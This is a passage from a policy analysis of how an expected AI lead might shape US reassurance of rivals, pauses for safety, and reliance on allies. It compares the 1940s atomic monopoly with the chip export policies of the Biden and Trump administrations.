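If fear of a future American threat could lead a rival to attack, the United States might try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. Patell and Guest accept that promises alone would fail if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it against that rival, but they expect real governments to be less certain.

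A rival has to worry only if such an advantage is possible, the United States is on course to get it, and Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders give each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 12.5%. In the first case of the preventive war example, where war costs 0.1, if China's chance of winning stays at 0.9 unless all three conditions hold, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.875 × 0.8, or 1.63, slightly more than the 1.61 from attacking. If Chinese leaders were certain of the first two conditions, the United States would have to persuade them that the chance of the third was no more than about 15%. Partial reassurance can therefore be enough, but it has to be much stronger if American dominance seems close.

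The simplest method is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in it. The rewards of dominance could far outweigh any damage to America's reputation, and such a powerful country would need other governments' trust less. The country's intentions could also change, either because voters elect a new president or because great power changes the people who hold it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

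Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to misuse its lead. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide how models behave, and limiting how the government uses powerful AI internally. Such limits would be more convincing than speeches, but only if foreign governments could check them. Patell and Guest answer the complaint that this would be a concession to adversaries by pointing out that the United States would be protecting itself from a war. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when that reduced its ability to win.

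Fearon describes an older form of reassurance, in which a rising state gives its rivals some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too. In AI, this might mean selling China better chips or sharing research, the opposite of what American export controls are meant to do. It could backfire, because technology that makes a rival feel safer may also make it better at attacking.

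Mueller suggests that an AI project run by several countries might worry Beijing less, even without China as a member, if Washington's partners seemed likely to restrain it. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. The White House did the opposite in its June 2026 memorandum on AI. The agreement that September to set up a channel for AI incidents was more reassuring, but Beijing won't learn from it what Washington intends to do with a lead.

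### Using a lead to slow down

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the idea that a lead gives time for safety. If the teams know each other's skill and hostility is 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing by winning comfortably. A real government might prefer to use its lead to get further ahead.

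In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had forced the decision. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

A leading company can evidently choose to slow down, but a pause by one company barely slows the race. Anthropic's six-week delay gave up much less of the American lead than its length suggests. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed closed models in early December, but Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its decision did not bind OpenAI or Google. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in its response to Amodei's essay that the delay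 would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A longer pause by all the American developers would use up more of the lead, so it would require a larger lead to begin with. A larger lead gives the leader more time to be careful, but it also gives rivals more reason to fear the future and consider sabotage. A pause could calm them if they believed that the leader would not use the time to prepare a bid for dominance. But while Chinese officials could read Amodei's announcement, they had no way to check how Anthropic was using its chips.

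## Does expecting to win lead a state to rely less on allies?

Leaders who expect a decisive strategic advantage might lose interest in allies long before they have it. Trump administration officials don't argue this in their public strategies, but they could believe it privately. American leaders have previously expected a new technology to give them lasting superiority, and how they treated allies at the time is another way to test this idea.

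Good evidence for it would have to meet four conditions:

- Leaders expected the technology to bring dominance.
- They changed their policy towards allies after they came to expect it.
- They gave the expectation as a reason, at least in private.
- Other causes do not explain the change equally well.

"Relying less on allies" can also mean either sharing less technology with them or cooperating less with them on defense. A state can refuse to share a technology with its allies and still defend them, use their bases and plan to fight beside them.

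### The American atomic monopoly

Britain and the United States worked together on the first atomic bombs. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' resources and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. In November 1945, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum, quoted in a State Department paper, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy.

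The three governments soon disagreed about what that phrase meant. Until the United Nations could control atomic weapons, Britain wanted either American bombs or the data to start making its own, according to *Control of Atomic Weapons*. Talks deadlocked on 15 April 1946. Canadian diplomats told Acheson that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King to take a strong position too, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946).

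Congress then ended the cooperation. Truman signed the McMahon Act, officially the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), on 1 August 1946. It kept nearly all information about nuclear weapons from every foreign country, including Britain. The United States would share information only about industrial uses, and only once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military ones.

Some American leaders expected a long nuclear monopoly. Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, according to War on the Rocks. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could support such a project. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

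Intelligence analysts' estimates fell between these extremes. Steury (2005) traces them in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946, the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1953 most likely, and they repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, the analysts gave the same date again in September, three days before Truman announced the test.

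Analysts had put too much weight on a Soviet shortage of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet engineers often had to use ore with as little as 1–2%. But a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The whole United States made 3–5 tons a year. The Soviet shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than analysts thought Soviet reserves could supply, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. Officials who count on a shortage of chips to hold China back could make a similar mistake.

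#### Did the monopoly change how Washington treated allies?

The McMahon Act meets the condition on timing, since Congress passed it when only the United States had the bomb, but the evidence on motives is weaker. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, argued that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary and that the bill would help the country keep its lead in research. She was arguing for protecting a lead, without assuming that it would last by itself.

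Espionage was at least as important. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the McMahon Act, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves told senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given bomb secrets to Soviet agents, and Congress tightened the bill's secrecy rules. Most members of Congress also did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain. Senator Brien McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement.

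The United States strengthened its ties with allies while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, as countries usually do after a major war. But it sent bombers to Britain in 1948 and signed the treaty that created NATO in April 1949, almost five months before the first Soviet nuclear test. At the time, American analysts expected the monopoly to last about four more years. The bomb made allied territory useful, because American bombers of the time could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back without help.

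Washington also needed its allies for uranium. Much of the best ore came from the Belgian Congo, and Britain had a claim to a share of it. In January 1948, Britain let the United States have nearly all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its say over American use of the bomb. Britain had enough leverage to get limited technical cooperation in return, though this was much less than Attlee had wanted.

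Attlee's government had already decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress had loosened the law slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the government share some secret nuclear data with other countries under strict conditions. But full cooperation did not return until July 1958, nearly nine years after the monopoly ended. By then, Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. If the monopoly had been the main obstacle to sharing, cooperation should have returned much sooner.

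The comparison with AI has limits. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) points out that AI development has no clear endpoint, unlike building a nuclear weapon. The US government also owned its bombs, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and want to sell them abroad. This gives Washington a reason to share AI that it did not have for sharing nuclear technology in 1946.

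### The Biden administration

Graham Webster, quoted in Programmable Mutter, calls the chip controls a high-stakes bet by Biden officials, some of whom feared that China would reach an AI turning point first. They thought holding China back was worth the lost exports and the damage to relations with Beijing. If expecting a decisive technology made leaders careless about allies, the effect should have appeared in the Biden administration.

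The Biden administration instead expanded American alliances. In 2021 it joined Britain in the AUKUS pact to help Australia obtain nuclear-powered submarines. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it raised the number of American troops in Europe from about 80,000 to 100,000. In 2023 it gained access to four more military sites in the Philippines, and Biden brought the leaders of Japan and South Korea to Camp David to agree on closer military cooperation.

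The administration sometimes acted without its allies. It left Afghanistan in 2021 on a timetable that several of them disliked, and France lost a large submarine contract because of AUKUS, but neither decision had much to do with AI. On AI, Washington announced the 2022 chip controls before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, and the Diffusion Rule would have put limits on chip sales to more than half of NATO's members. As in 1946, the government was more willing to keep a technology from its allies than to stop defending them.

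Biden had valued alliances for decades, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have given almost any president a reason to reinforce Europe, so it is unclear whether expecting a powerful AI made him want allies more. But his record shows that expecting one is not enough to make a government want allies less.

### The Trump administration and the H200

Since 2025, the Trump administration has pressed allies harder to take over their own defence, but it is less clear whether its leaders expect a decisive AI lead. Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that the government treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor, and Trump's slogans support that reading. However, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defining winning as having 80% of the world use American technology. A country can lose a lead in adoption,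 so winning in this sense would not be decisive.

The administration's decisions on chips for China are a better test of its belief than its slogans are, because those decisions do harm if the belief is right. In July 2025, it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China, about three months after blocking the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision a "strategic misstep" that endangered the American edge in AI.

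Trump went further in December 2025, when he agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, which has about the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. In January, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export it case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, would pass through the United States so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff on them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

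Chinese buyers and their suppliers sought licences for 3.4 million AI chips, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved customers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. If every approved chip performed like an H100, they would have about 11 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, or about three-quarters of Colossus 2's.

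Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the records cover approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 and mark them "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the three months to 25 October 2026. But Beijing restricted imports, letting in far fewer chips than American officials were willing to sell, and in November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

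This willingness is hard to reconcile with a belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first will rule the rest, since someone with that belief would not want to sell a rival hundreds of thousands of chips that could speed up its research. But a president might hold that belief and still approve the sale under pressure. Trump approved the H200 soon after a trade truce with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia, and China's hold over rare earths gave Beijing leverage. Rubio had said in June 2025 that China could hold American dependence on its rare earths "over our head".

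#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026, the administration moved the other way by issuing a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules.

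According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 units each, which is less than a hundredth of the Huawei site's capacity. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading Chinese customers over several connected sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

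The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, so Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company would need one. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Singapore helped to launch Pax Silica less than a year earlier, but both face the new restrictions. At the same time, the administration formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, so Biden's limits no longer apply to Poland.

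The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A president who considered the AI race decisive would probably have been less sympathetic to the delay.

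Senators have taken a harder line, proposing a bill that would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The proposal implies that the United States needs their cooperation.

### Comparing the three periods

| Period | Did leaders expect a decisive lead? | Sharing the technology with allies | Defending allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Truman and Groves expected a long monopoly, but some scientists did not | Congress ended most cooperation in 1946 | The US helped to found NATO in 1949 |
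| Biden, 2021–25 | Several key officials thought one was possible | Close allies kept access, but the Diffusion Rule would have limited others | The US reinforced Europe and deepened its Asian alliances |
| Trump, since 2025 | Officials promise dominance but have approved large chip sales to China | The US promotes sales, but cut off foreign users of two models for 18 days in June 2026 | The US wants allies to take over more of their own defence |

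Burden-shifting is strongest in the third period, when the evidence that leaders expected dominance is weakest. If expecting dominance made leaders want fewer defence commitments, burden-shifting should have been strongest in the first two periods.

Three periods in one country's history cannot settle the question, because the world of 1949 differed from that of 2026 in many ways and leaders rarely record all their reasons. The comparison shows that high expectations of winning don't always weaken alliances, but they may still have a small effect that other pressures obscure.

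### Other explanations for burden-shifting

Trump complained about the cost of allies long before Washington was discussing an AI race. In September 1987, he paid almost $95,000 for full-page newspaper advertisements that accused Japan and other countries of taking advantage of American protection. At a NATO summit in 2018, he told allies that the United States might go its own way if they did not spend more on defense. In July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, his administration announced plans to withdraw nearly 12,000 troops from Germany. Biden later stopped the withdrawal.

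The order of events in Trump's second term also counts against the idea that expecting to win the AI race made him rely less on allies. NATO members agreed to the 5% spending target in June 2025, a month before the AI Action Plan. The National Security Strategy, which told allies to take responsibility for their regions, was dated November 2025 and published in December. Trump didn't promise a "decisive and enduring" AI advantage until June 2026. He and his advisers may have believed in it earlier, but there is no evidence that this belief changed what they wanted from allies.

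In *Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues, 2026), Ariel Levite also attributes the strategy to Trump's "deeply rooted worldview," in which the United States deals with other countries transactionally and alliances based on shared values have no real role. James Acton cautions that the strategy may not guide policy for long, because Michael Anton, the official who reportedly wrote most of it, has since left the government.

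Limited forces are another good explanation, especially for the Pentagon's planners. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief since 2025, argued in *The Strategy of Denial* (2021) that the United States should concentrate on keeping China from dominating Asia and leave more of Europe's defence to Europeans. His argument depends on geography and military power, and it would hold even if AI had advanced much less. The shortage has since become more obvious. In the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces reportedly fired about a quarter of their THAAD missile defence interceptors, which a lead in AI models would not quickly replace.

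Trade disputes account for much of the remaining friction. In April 2025, Trump announced tariffs of 24% on Japan and 20% on the EU, using a formula based on America's trade deficit with each. Neither defence spending nor a place in the AI supply chain affected the rates. Evan Feigenbaum, another of the Carnegie scholars, complains that Washington is imposing tariffs on its closest Asian allies and coercing them into investing while asking them to help balance China.

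Together, these causes explain who Trump puts pressure on, when he does it and the reasons he gives. AI might be another cause. For example, a Pentagon official who expected autonomous weapons to make up for missing troops might accept a larger withdrawal from Europe. But that official would need confidence in weapons that the armed forces had not yet bought in large numbers, and there is no public record of anyone justifying a specific withdrawal this way.

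AI has a more visible effect on the sharing of technology. Officials who restrict a chip or model often cite its power as the reason, as in the June 2026 order, and allies soon lose access. The claim that a state expecting to win relies less on allies is therefore stronger if it is limited to technology. Even then, fear that spies or smugglers will pass the technology to a rival usually explains the restriction at least as well as a wish to manage without allies does.

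### Surveys, experiments and wargames

No published survey, experiment or wargame appears to measure whether expecting an AI lead makes people want to rely less on allies. Polling organisations ask Americans about NATO and, separately, about AI. A correlation between optimism about AI and lower support for NATO would not show that one causes the other, because age, party or general trust in government might explain both.

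Wargames on AI have examined other questions. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of language models. They varied how accurate an AI-enabled weapon was and how much training its operators had, but not whether players expected the United States to win an AI race, so the study offers little evidence about how that expectation affects the treatment of allies.

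In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and companies competing to develop AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years, and reported that racing tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding disaster. The games had no comparison group with lower expectations of AI, and the players knew that transformative AI would probably appear, since the game was about it.

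Researchers could test the claim more directly by randomly assigning officials to read one of two forecasts, in which the United States either gains a decisive AI lead or stays a few months ahead of China. The officials would then decide how many troops to keep in Germany and Japan, and which allies should get the best American models. Asking about troops and technology separately would show whether the forecast affected one decision more than the other.

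Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for keeping the troops from 50% to 40%, at the usual significance level. With 100 in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 20 percentage points. Few governments would let 800 officials take part, and students or members of the public might not react as officials would. Even officials might answer differently in a real crisis than in a hypothetical one.
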